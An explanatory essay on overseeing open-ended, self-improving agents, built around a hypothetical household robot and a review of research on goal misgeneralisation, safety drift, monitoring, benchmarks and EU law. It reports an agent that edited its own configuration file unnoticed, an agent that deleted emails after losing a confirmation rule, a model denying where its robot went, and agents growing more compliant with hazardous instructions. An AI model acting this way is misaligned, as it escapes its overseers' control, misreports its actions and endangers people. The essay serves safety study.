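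Open-ended agents are the extreme case, because their designers want them to keep producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) formally defines open-endedness. A system makes a series of products, such as buildings, strategies or trained policies. An observer studies the first t products and then predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the expected loss, averaged over any randomness in the products.

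The system is *novel* if an observer who stops learning at t always has a harder product still to come:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of a given product:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

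Suppose an agent in a building game finishes one house a day. Each house uses all the techniques of the earlier houses plus one new one. The observer predicts every technique they have seen and misses the rest, so the loss is T − t:

| Observer stops watching after | Techniques missed in house 10 | In house 20 | In house 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| House 9 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
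| House 19 | – | 1 | 11 |
| House 29 | – | – | 1 |

The numbers rise along each row, so the agent is novel. They fall down each column, so it is also learnable.

The noisy television that distracts novelty-seeking agents fails the first condition, because the expected loss stays level once the observer knows that every dot is random. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, the television fails the second condition, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

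Strictly, the first condition requires an agent to keep making new products forever, which no existing embodied agent can be guaranteed to do. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. They put the limit for the Adaptive Agent Team's XLand agent at about a month of training, after which its novelty began to level off. The arguments below also apply to such agents, but only while they keep changing.

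### Do safety checks expire?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that nobody can certify an open-ended agent once and for all. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A does, and let Mₜ be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the observer accepts a product if its risk is no more than some threshold ε. The certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

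Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε

In the building game, an inspector might approve house 10 even though house 30 would be too dangerous to approve, so we can infer little about house 30 from the approval of house 10.

Taken literally, the formula covers only the milder version of this problem. Both risks depend on Mₜ, so the inspector could work out at time t that house 30 would be unacceptable. In the worse version, house 30 also looks safe at time t, and only someone who had seen the houses in between could tell that it would collapse. The argument depends on this worse version, where the estimate of risk is itself out of date.

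Neither case follows from the definition of open-endedness alone. Novelty guarantees that an observer that has stopped learning will find later products harder to predict, but an agent could build increasingly strange houses that are all sound. Sheth and colleagues give a second version of the formula for whether products match human values, and acknowledge that it can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. So novelty gives us less reason to trust an old safety check, but we need other evidence to expect harm.

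But the observer can keep watching. In the table, someone who has seen every house so far misses only one technique in the next. Hughes and colleagues make the related point about oversight that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand what it produces.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because learnability compares two observers of the *same* product and doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's prediction will be as good as today's. Suppose house T uses T² techniques instead of T, so that the loss is T² − t². Both conditions still hold, and watching more houses always helps. But someone who has watched every house up to yesterday still misses more techniques each day, from 19 in house 10 to 59 in house 30.

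The agent may also cause harm before an observer learns that its behaviour has changed. For example, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day might, on some random day, pick up a dangerous habit that affects 1% of them. If an inspector visits every 30 days, the habit will last about 15 days on average before the next visit, long enough for about three dangerous attempts. Constant monitoring would shorten the delay, but people may not recognise a habit as dangerous until it has caused an accident.

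Sheth and colleagues cite a report of such a delay in OpenClaw, a software agent with no body. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, one of its own configuration files, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. (The agents on the island had a file of the same name, with an instruction not to modify it.) Nobody was looking during those two weeks, but the behaviour was learnable, because anyone who opened OpenClaw's file could presumably have seen the new instructions.

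### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

We can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve without predicting how. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make on each turn, but they knew it would try to win, and it won. A spectator with an even chance of guessing each of 40 moves has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing them all, but may still be almost certain of the result.

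As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. This is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of an AI smarter than any person. Someone who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. The proof seems right for an unaided person who has to predict every decision. It doesn't rule out predicting many decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. A person with a copy of the program could also predict its decisions by running it, without being as smart as the program.

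The distinction also matters for the definition of open-endedness, because the observer chooses what to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go through self-play, as open-ended for human experts, since it kept finding strategies that surprised them. But an observer who predicted only whether AlphaGo would beat a human would hardly ever have been surprised late in its training. Similarly, a robot could keep inventing new ways to tidy a room while remaining entirely predictable about whether it breaks anything, which developers would presumably like.

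But a predictable outcome is less reassuring in a kitchen than in chess. Chess moves can't hurt anyone, so only the result matters. A competent robot told to clear the worktop will almost certainly clear it, but it might do so by sweeping the glasses into the bin. Yampolskiy notes that there are endless routes to any desirable state of the world, and that most have bad side effects. We therefore also need to predict at least whether the robot's actions will stay within certain limits.

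Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the goal. If an agent never builds a shelter by accident, then

P(it builds a shelter) = P(its goal is a shelter) × P(it succeeds, given that goal)

An agent that is much better at a task can also be much harder to predict if it chooses its own goals. If a player tells a beginner to build a shelter and it succeeds half the time, the probability that it builds one is 0.5. An expert might succeed 95% of the time, but if it picks its goal at random from ten, one of which is building a shelter, that probability is 0.095.

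Yampolskiy's argument is mostly about agents whose final goal we know, though he concedes that in most real cases we may know it only vaguely. We know even less about the goals of agents that set their own. The thirteen agents on the island soon diverged from identical starts, but a spectator could still have guessed that most would build, climb or throw things, because the island offered little else to do. So when we don't know an agent's goals, we may learn more about its future behaviour from its surroundings and abilities.

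### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent's goal may also differ from the one its developers believe they taught it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct, but the agent could have earned it in training by pursuing either the intended goal or the unintended one.

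*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, the world sometimes contained an expert character that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone.

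The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, losing reward at almost every step, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It could see its past rewards, so it had enough information to realise that the anti-expert was wrong.

In another test, the agent saw everything upside down and got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of skill lowered its score only slightly. Its score fell much further when it kept its skills and used them to follow the wrong guide.

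Watching more episodes with the expert would not have helped anyone predict this. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "copy your partner" lead to the same behaviour whenever the partner is right, so even a thousand such episodes would not change the odds between the two explanations. A single episode with a bad partner would nearly show which one is correct. An observer therefore needs to see the agent in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, and it is hard to think of all of those in advance.

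Researchers can at least tell afterwards whether an agent failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it lost its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test of whether a goal-directed agent or a mindless device better explains a path through a grid. When the researchers moved the goal, one policy still went to the old position, and the test correctly classified it as goal-directed. Another policy had lost its skill, and the test classified it as a device.

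The agent with the spheres got no further training during its test. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning, in a two-dimensional world where it earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, it always gained by getting faster, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

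In that case, continued learning eventually corrected the goal. But when the researchers changed the world so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut down the last one, and further learning couldn't undo the loss.

We know less about how often goals misgeneralise in practice. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem, although they found the spheres example in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. Their definition also covers only behaviour. Saying that the agent had the goal of following its partner means only that it acted as if it did. It may not have represented that goal or wanted anything.

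### Less caution with experience

In recent experiments, agents became less safe as they learned from their own experience, even when that experience was harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated household (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). A language model with fixed weights carried out 269 harmless tasks and stored short lessons from them in memory. The researchers then gave it hazardous instructions and added the most relevant lessons to its prompt.

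To check whether any effect came merely from a longer prompt, they also replaced the lessons with extra text in the general instructions. The table shows how often each model went along with the hazardous instructions:

| Model | Without memory | With extra text instead of lessons | With lessons from harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
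| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The smallest increase could easily be chance. But in a second version of the experiment, which fixed the agents' memory in advance, the rate rose by 3 to 12 percentage points for all seven models tested. None of these models is current, and newer ones may behave differently.

The lessons look harmless. In one prompt that Zhao and colleagues print, the instruction is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The lessons advise the agent to focus on the main goal, avoid distractions and find an object before using it. This is good advice for finishing a task, but it doesn't help the agent decide when to refuse one.

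Agents may become less safe with memory partly because they become more competent. Human reviewers read the cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household-task cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer, so it could complete a task it had previously failed. In those cases the agent may never have been cautious. A safety test of an unskilled agent can therefore make it look safer than it will be once it learns.

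The overall drift was fairly predictable. In the household experiment, the rate at which agents obeyed dangerous instructions rose early and then stayed high. Someone who had watched a few of these agents could have made a good guess about how the next one's rate would change, but not about which dangerous instruction it would obey next. The researchers also tried adding memories of refusing harmful tasks. In their web experiments with GPT-4o, this kept the rate down, but the agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks.

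Agents without bodies show similar changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that language models' safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had set themselves. In another test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first and 54.4% after it had built up memories from ordinary programming. Its rate of successfully producing harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it often accepted requests that it failed to fulfil.

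*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that couldn't. The assistants that changed themselves completed more of the final test tasks, 47% compared with 36%, but failed 44% of the safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. The size of this effect is easy to overstate, because the researchers had searched for sequences of tasks that produced this pattern. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the failure rates were 32% for the assistants that changed themselves and 24% for the unchanged copies. That is a fairer comparison, though it still comes from a search for failures.

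There is less evidence about physical robots. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists drift in self-improving agents among the risks to embodied AI. It cites Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots as a sign that capabilities can grow quickly and without supervision. This seems too strong, because the robots took about eight hours to get better at pushing a banana. Ghasemipour and colleagues also measured what the robots could do, and didn't test whether they had become less careful. A robot that learns from practice could well drift as the simulated household agents did, but someone would have to measure how careful it is before and after practice to find out.

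### Creativity and control

Developers could make an agent much more predictable by fixing its goals and stopping its learning, but it would then stop discovering anything. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, treat this tension between control and creativity as the central safety problem for open-ended systems. They distinguish the *ideal objective* (what the designer hopes for) from the *explicit incentives* (what the system rewards). A learning agent may also acquire *agent incentives* of its own.

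In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved hunger because it helped their ancestors do both, but now that food is plentiful, many people overeat. For a robot that practises by itself, the ideal objective might be to become a safe and useful helper, and the explicit incentive might be to get a high score from a judge. The robot's own incentives would be the habits that had earned that score, and these might no longer make sense in a new house.

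In ordinary training, designers try to reward the thing they want, whereas in open-ended search they set up conditions, such as a competition or a reward for novelty, that they hope will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to a regulator of an economy, who has a great deal of influence but only indirect control, so the results are harder to foresee.

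They also see value in the gap between incentives and goals. People care about justice and art, and use birth control, although evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. An agent that outgrew its training incentives might likewise develop better goals than its designers knew how to specify. This is possible, but we judge the human case by human values, so naturally we like the result. Such an agent could just as easily abandon goals we wanted it to keep.

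The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without solving the problem. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety together, because improving any two must make the third worse. That is plausible for a robot in a kitchen, where every new behaviour is a risk until someone has checked it, but less convincing for a simulator, where OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents could discover box surfing without hurting anyone.

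Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability directly by running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue separately with different random choices. The further the copies diverge, the less anyone could have predicted from their shared history. The island experiment similarly started thirteen agents in the same state.

For a household robot, researchers could count what the simulated copies break separately from what they invent. If 60 copies each practised for a simulated month and none did anything dangerous, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such months would include a dangerous act. Because a simulator can run faster than real time, the copies could also show next month's behaviour early, which would give observers a chance to study it before the real robot got there. But all the copies would share the simulator's errors,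 and the real robot would keep learning from a house that none of them had seen.

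## How can people oversee an agent that sets its own goals?

Suppose a family has a robot that loads the dishwasher by day and practises at night while everyone is asleep. A task setter proposes exercises, the robot attempts them, and a judge scores videos of the attempts. The robot also writes notes for the next night. By morning, the system has trained a new version of the robot's policy on the attempts that passed. This example is hypothetical, but laboratories have already built each of the robot's components.

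### Where a person can step in

Two things go wrong that night. The task setter proposes that the robot carry a kettle of boiling water to the table, because the family makes tea every morning and the robot has never tried this task. The robot also finds that it can load the dishwasher faster by dropping each plate from just above the rack.

| Where a person can step in | What they could do | Effect on the kettle task | Effect on the dropped plates |
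| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task setter's instructions | Write "no heat, blades or glass at night" | Usually prevents it | None, since loading the dishwasher is allowed |
| List of permitted tasks | Have software reject anything not listed | Prevents it | None, for the same reason |
| Environment | Unplug the kettle and put out plastic plates | Makes it harmless | Saves the china but hides the habit |
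| Judge | Count any dropped object as a failure | None, if the robot carries the kettle well | Discourages it, if the camera shows the drop |
| Memory files | Read the new notes each morning | Reveals it only afterwards | Reveals it, if the robot wrote it down |
| Release of the new version | Test it with real plates before installing it | Reveals it only if a test involves kettles | Reveals it |

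The task setter's prompt is the easiest thing to change, and the SIMA Team could shift what their agent practised by rewording it. But a model may not apply a prompt as intended. If the prompt rules out tasks involving heat, for example, the model may still propose one that uses a kettle. A list of allowed tasks enforced by ordinary software, like the eight that Fang and colleagues gave their robot, is stricter, but the robot can never practise a task that nobody thought to list.

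Changes to the environment, such as unplugging a kettle, work even when every model in the system is wrong, because the kettle stays cold whatever task the task setter proposes. But these changes can also make practice misleading, because a robot that has only dropped plastic plates has had no reason to learn that dropping plates is bad.

The judge might even encourage the habit. SIMA 2's judge marks agents down for unnecessary actions, and a similar judge could treat lowering a plate the last few centimetres as unnecessary. People can rewrite the scoring rules, but the judge will still make mistakes applying them.

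Memory files are easy to read at first. But the island agents' files grew at a roughly steady rate, and *Is this machine playing?* reports that the agents rarely deleted anything, so a reviewer would have more to read every week. If the robot learned to drop plates through a change in its weights, there may be no note about it. A reviewer could also approve every note and still miss a problem, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmless-looking lessons made agents less cautious.

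Holding back the robot's new version until someone has tested it gives the family a last chance to discover that it drops plates before it serves breakfast. This causes little disruption, because the robot can keep running yesterday's version during the test. If a fault gets through anyway, the family can reinstall the old version, but that won't repair anything the robot has already broken.

The family also needs something that can stop the robot while they are asleep. According to Parada, the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect that someone is coming too close and bring a robot to a safe stop. Hansen and Xu report that it also monitors continuous video for spills and slips, which it could miss in still images. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A separate sensor that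 cuts the motors would be more dependable because it doesn't need a model to understand the scene, though a robot that freezes while holding a hot kettle is still dangerous.

### Why people can't approve every task

The family could insist on approving each exercise in advance. Fang and colleagues' robot made 456 attempts in six hours. If the family's robot works at that pace and tries each task three times, someone has to read 152 proposals a night, which takes 76 minutes at 30 seconds each. A company that did this for 10,000 robots would need nearly 1,600 people working eight-hour shifts. Since almost all the proposals would be harmless, the reviewers would probably soon approve them without much thought. They also couldn't tell from a proposal to "load the dishwasher" that the robot was going to drop the plates.

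Sheth and colleagues recommend supervision in layers, in which a monitor that is cheap to run screens everything and passes worrying cases to a more capable model or a person. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest, it would flag about 31,800 of the 1.52 million proposals that the 10,000 robots make each night, which 33 people could read. It would also miss 76 dangerous proposals a night.

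People can estimate what the filter misses by watching a random sample of attempts. If the robot drops a plate in one attempt in 10, a reviewer who watches 20 of the 456 attempts has an 88% chance of seeing it happen. If it drops a plate in one attempt in 100, the chance is only 18%. Sampling therefore works well for finding frequent problems but poorly for finding rare ones. Reviewers can improve their odds by looking first at new kinds of task and at attempts the judge passed.

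Each new version then needs fresh tests, because the robot has changed since the last ones. If the old version breaks a plate in 1% of loads and the new one in 3%, testers would need roughly 770 loads with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulator could run that many overnight, but *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, warns that safety results from simulation don't necessarily transfer to real robots. Testers also need new scenes each time, because the robot may do well on the old ones only because it has learned them.

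Frequent releases make this harder. If the tests catch 95% of bad versions and the robot produces a bad version every night for a month, there is a 79% chance that at least one gets through. Releasing once a month reduces the number of times a bad version could get through, but each release contains a month's worth of changes. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much a system may change at each step, so that people can keep up. For the robot, this might mean adding one new kind of task per release.

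### A rule that disappeared

A sensible rule can fail if the agent loses it. Sheth and colleagues, citing a 2026 report by Flynn, describe a software agent called OpenClaw, which had no body and was working on a user's real email inbox. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software replaced older parts of the conversation with a shorter version that left out that instruction. The agent continued its task and began deleting emails. The user tried to stop it remotely but couldn't.

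The agent broke the rule without being attacked and without needing to reject it. The rule was only text in a conversation, and nothing marked it for the software as more important than the other sentences. The user could have protected the inbox better with a permission setting that blocked deletion without confirmation, because compaction can't remove a setting in the email system.

Long-running embodied agents use the same kind of memory. The agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* also compacted their conversations, and they had instructions to save whatever had to survive, such as unfinished work and next steps. This helps, but it depends on the agent recognising what is important. On the island, the software restarted the conversation every hour with the standing instructions at the beginning, so their rules could not gradually drop out.

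The family would give the household robot many of its rules in passing. If a parent says at dinner that it mustn't go into the baby's room, the system should set that boundary in the navigation software as well as keeping it in the conversation history. The stop button should likewise work without going through the model, and the family should test it before they need it.

### How well do robots follow safety rules?

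Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is the best-known set of tests for this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced its second edition, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models recognise how a situation could injure someone, stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use, and notice danger developing in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every leading model tested violated the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. Those models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

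Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually meet industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which grades the reliability of safety functions. For a function in constant use, the lowest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. We can't convert a score on deliberately difficult questions into failures per hour, but a model that gets 30% of them wrong shouldn't be a robot's only safeguard.

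Google DeepMind has added to the benchmark twice in 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The last two abilities would be particularly useful in a robot that proposes its own exercises. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which came out on 10 November, measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a score of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon.

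This is a very good score, though one jailbreak in 200 still works. If an attacker tried 200 prompts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 63%. The score is also of little use for judging the risk in the family's kitchen at night, where nobody is trying to trick the robot and the danger comes from its own proposals and habits.

A test with real robot arms gave much worse results. In RoboHarm, published in September, the group Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 control of two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.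 Trials without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm, because the robot may have failed at the task. Popular AI concludes that refusals are a weak safety boundary and that the machine itself needs limits.

A model that acts safely in a text scenario may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always acted safely and honestly when the situations were described in text, but they did much worse when controlling a simulated robot, and often misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often this behavior would occur in a home.

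This result is a serious problem for the task filter. A filter that reads only the words of a proposal is doing the kind of task the models did well on, but the danger may depend on what is in the room. Giving the filter a current image of the room would probably help, though it could misread the image too.

The same experiments suggest that the family shouldn't rely on the robot's account of the night. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. This is worse than leaving a cause out of an explanation, because the user asked directly what happened. A log of the robot's position that the model can't edit would show where the robot went.

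Passing all these tests wouldn't determine what a robot may do in a particular home. *ARC* makes this point about ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify a whole system or set a robot's permissions at a particular site. A family with a toddler needs different limits from a couple without children, even if they buy the same robot.

### What developers have done so far

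Developers have mostly controlled where their agents act and who can use them. The SIMA Team released SIMA 2 as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and game developers, and worked with Google DeepMind's responsible development team. A limited preview lets outsiders find problems while few people depend on the agent. It doesn't control what the agent practises, but that matters much less in a video game than it would for a robot in a kitchen.

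The Minecraft researchers had a live dashboard with controls for pausing or ending the run. They never used these controls, so the run did not test how well they would have worked. The researchers also prevented the programs that the agents ran in the game from writing files or starting other processes. They restricted the agents' own machines less, giving each agent a command line and web search for its work. According to the record, none of the 2,839 programs the players ran during the session made a network request.

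A fifth agent, called the Observer, reviewed the four players' work. It was told to check their claims against the record, report cheating or made-up results, and leave their strategy alone. It found no cheating, and neither did the researchers when they read a sample of the logs. This is a small working example of layered supervision, in which a model follows everything and people check part of it. But the Observer ran on the same Gemini model as the players, so it could have shared their blind spots. The researchers could have tested it by planting a few false claims for it to find.

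On the island, each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer with no network access except to the island. The researchers recorded enough to replay any moment of a run. Thirteen agents ran for thirty hours each, and instead of watching all 390 hours, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to divide the behaviour into labelled activities. Such a summary could help a family see what their robot did overnight, as long as someone sometimes checks the labels against the recording.

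One of the island's controls was weaker than it looked because it relied on each agent to obey the instruction not to modify SOUL.md. A file permission would have enforced that rule. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, prevented their coding agents from changing the robot's safety limits and success checks.

None of these projects involved a robot that invents its own tasks while operating near people. The laboratory studies used robots, but people chose the tasks, or the kinds of task, that the robots worked on.

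### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which includes machines that go on learning after sale. Manufacturers will have to:

- assess the hazards they can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve, as well as from the machine they sell
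- keep the machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space
- prevent changes to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe
- enable records of safety-related decisions by software safety systems, kept for a year, and of safety software versions, kept for five years.

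The regulation requires an outside body to assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. If a robot's policy keeps learning but its emergency stop is fixed, the learning policy would not by itself trigger this requirement. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to avoid using learning in the safety system, which seems sensible while learned safety behaviour is so unreliable.

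The requirements match several of the kitchen controls. A list of permitted tasks helps define the task, locked doors and speed limits define the movement space, and the version records help investigators find when a fault appeared. It is less clear how the rules would apply to an agent that invents tasks. A manufacturer might define the task as "household chores", which would exclude very little. Dropping plates would also be within the defined task and movement space, so only a careful hazard assessment would deal with it.

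The regulation may not apply to the family's robot, because it excludes many household appliances that other EU product rules cover. It is more clearly relevant to a learning robot in a factory.

### Should agents have this freedom?

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety work must come before open-ended agents are deployed, and that policymakers should require audits of sufficiently capable ones. They don't want to restrict open-ended research in general. They write that more creative freedom may be acceptable in art or games, while robotics may need tighter limits until there is adequate oversight. They also argue that finding risks early preserves the benefits of these systems, because it reduces both serious failures and the excessive regulation that might follow. This is their response to the objection that such systems may be impossible to constrain, so safety rules would only remove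 their benefits.

That reply depends on people finding the risks early. It works for the dropped plates, which a test with real china would reveal. It is less convincing for a habit that appears only after months of practice, because nobody can study the habit until some robot has practised that long. This is a good reason to let copies of the robot practise in simulation first, and to release it to a few homes before many.

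Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that people guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from. They argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and that open-ended discovery will help people manage its risks, much as societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They also think research on open-ended systems is essential for deploying any increasingly general and autonomous AI safely.

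The comparison with society is weak in one respect, because norms and institutions developed over generations, while the robot could change every night. Still, Hughes and colleagues' condition brings them close to Sheth and colleagues in practice, since both groups want people to keep understanding what the system produces. But if understanding falls behind, Sheth and colleagues would hold back deployment, whereas Hughes and colleagues expect further open-ended research to be part of the solution.

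The MIT researchers behind the island would let agents play freely only in worlds built for it. Their paper compares an agent to a child, who should explore when the setting is appropriate and strictly follow instructions when it isn't. It gives a car on the road and a robot in a factory as examples of agents that shouldn't improvise. This would rule out free play in the family's kitchen at night. The robot could instead practise in a simulated copy of the kitchen, and the family would install what it had learned after testing. Someone would still have to check that both the skills and the caution carry over to the real kitchen.

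Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up. The highest level is for systems that can write and run new code by themselves. They argue that the risks to people increase with each level, and that safety risks are the most worrying because mistakes can kill people. They support agents that leave people some control.

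One objection is that a single scale can hide which parts of autonomy matter. The Minecraft agents wrote and ran thousands of programs by themselves, which would put them near the top of the scale, yet they could hardly have hurt anyone. The family's robot might write no code and still scald a child. It seems better to ask what an agent can affect, whether people can undo those effects, and who can stop the agent.

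Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger as a warning about giving up control gradually. After a hundred nights without a problem, the family might add the kettle to the list, stop reading the notes and let new versions install automatically. Each change would seem reasonable, but on most of those nights, an earlier version of the robot would have been working, with plastic plates and a cold kettle.
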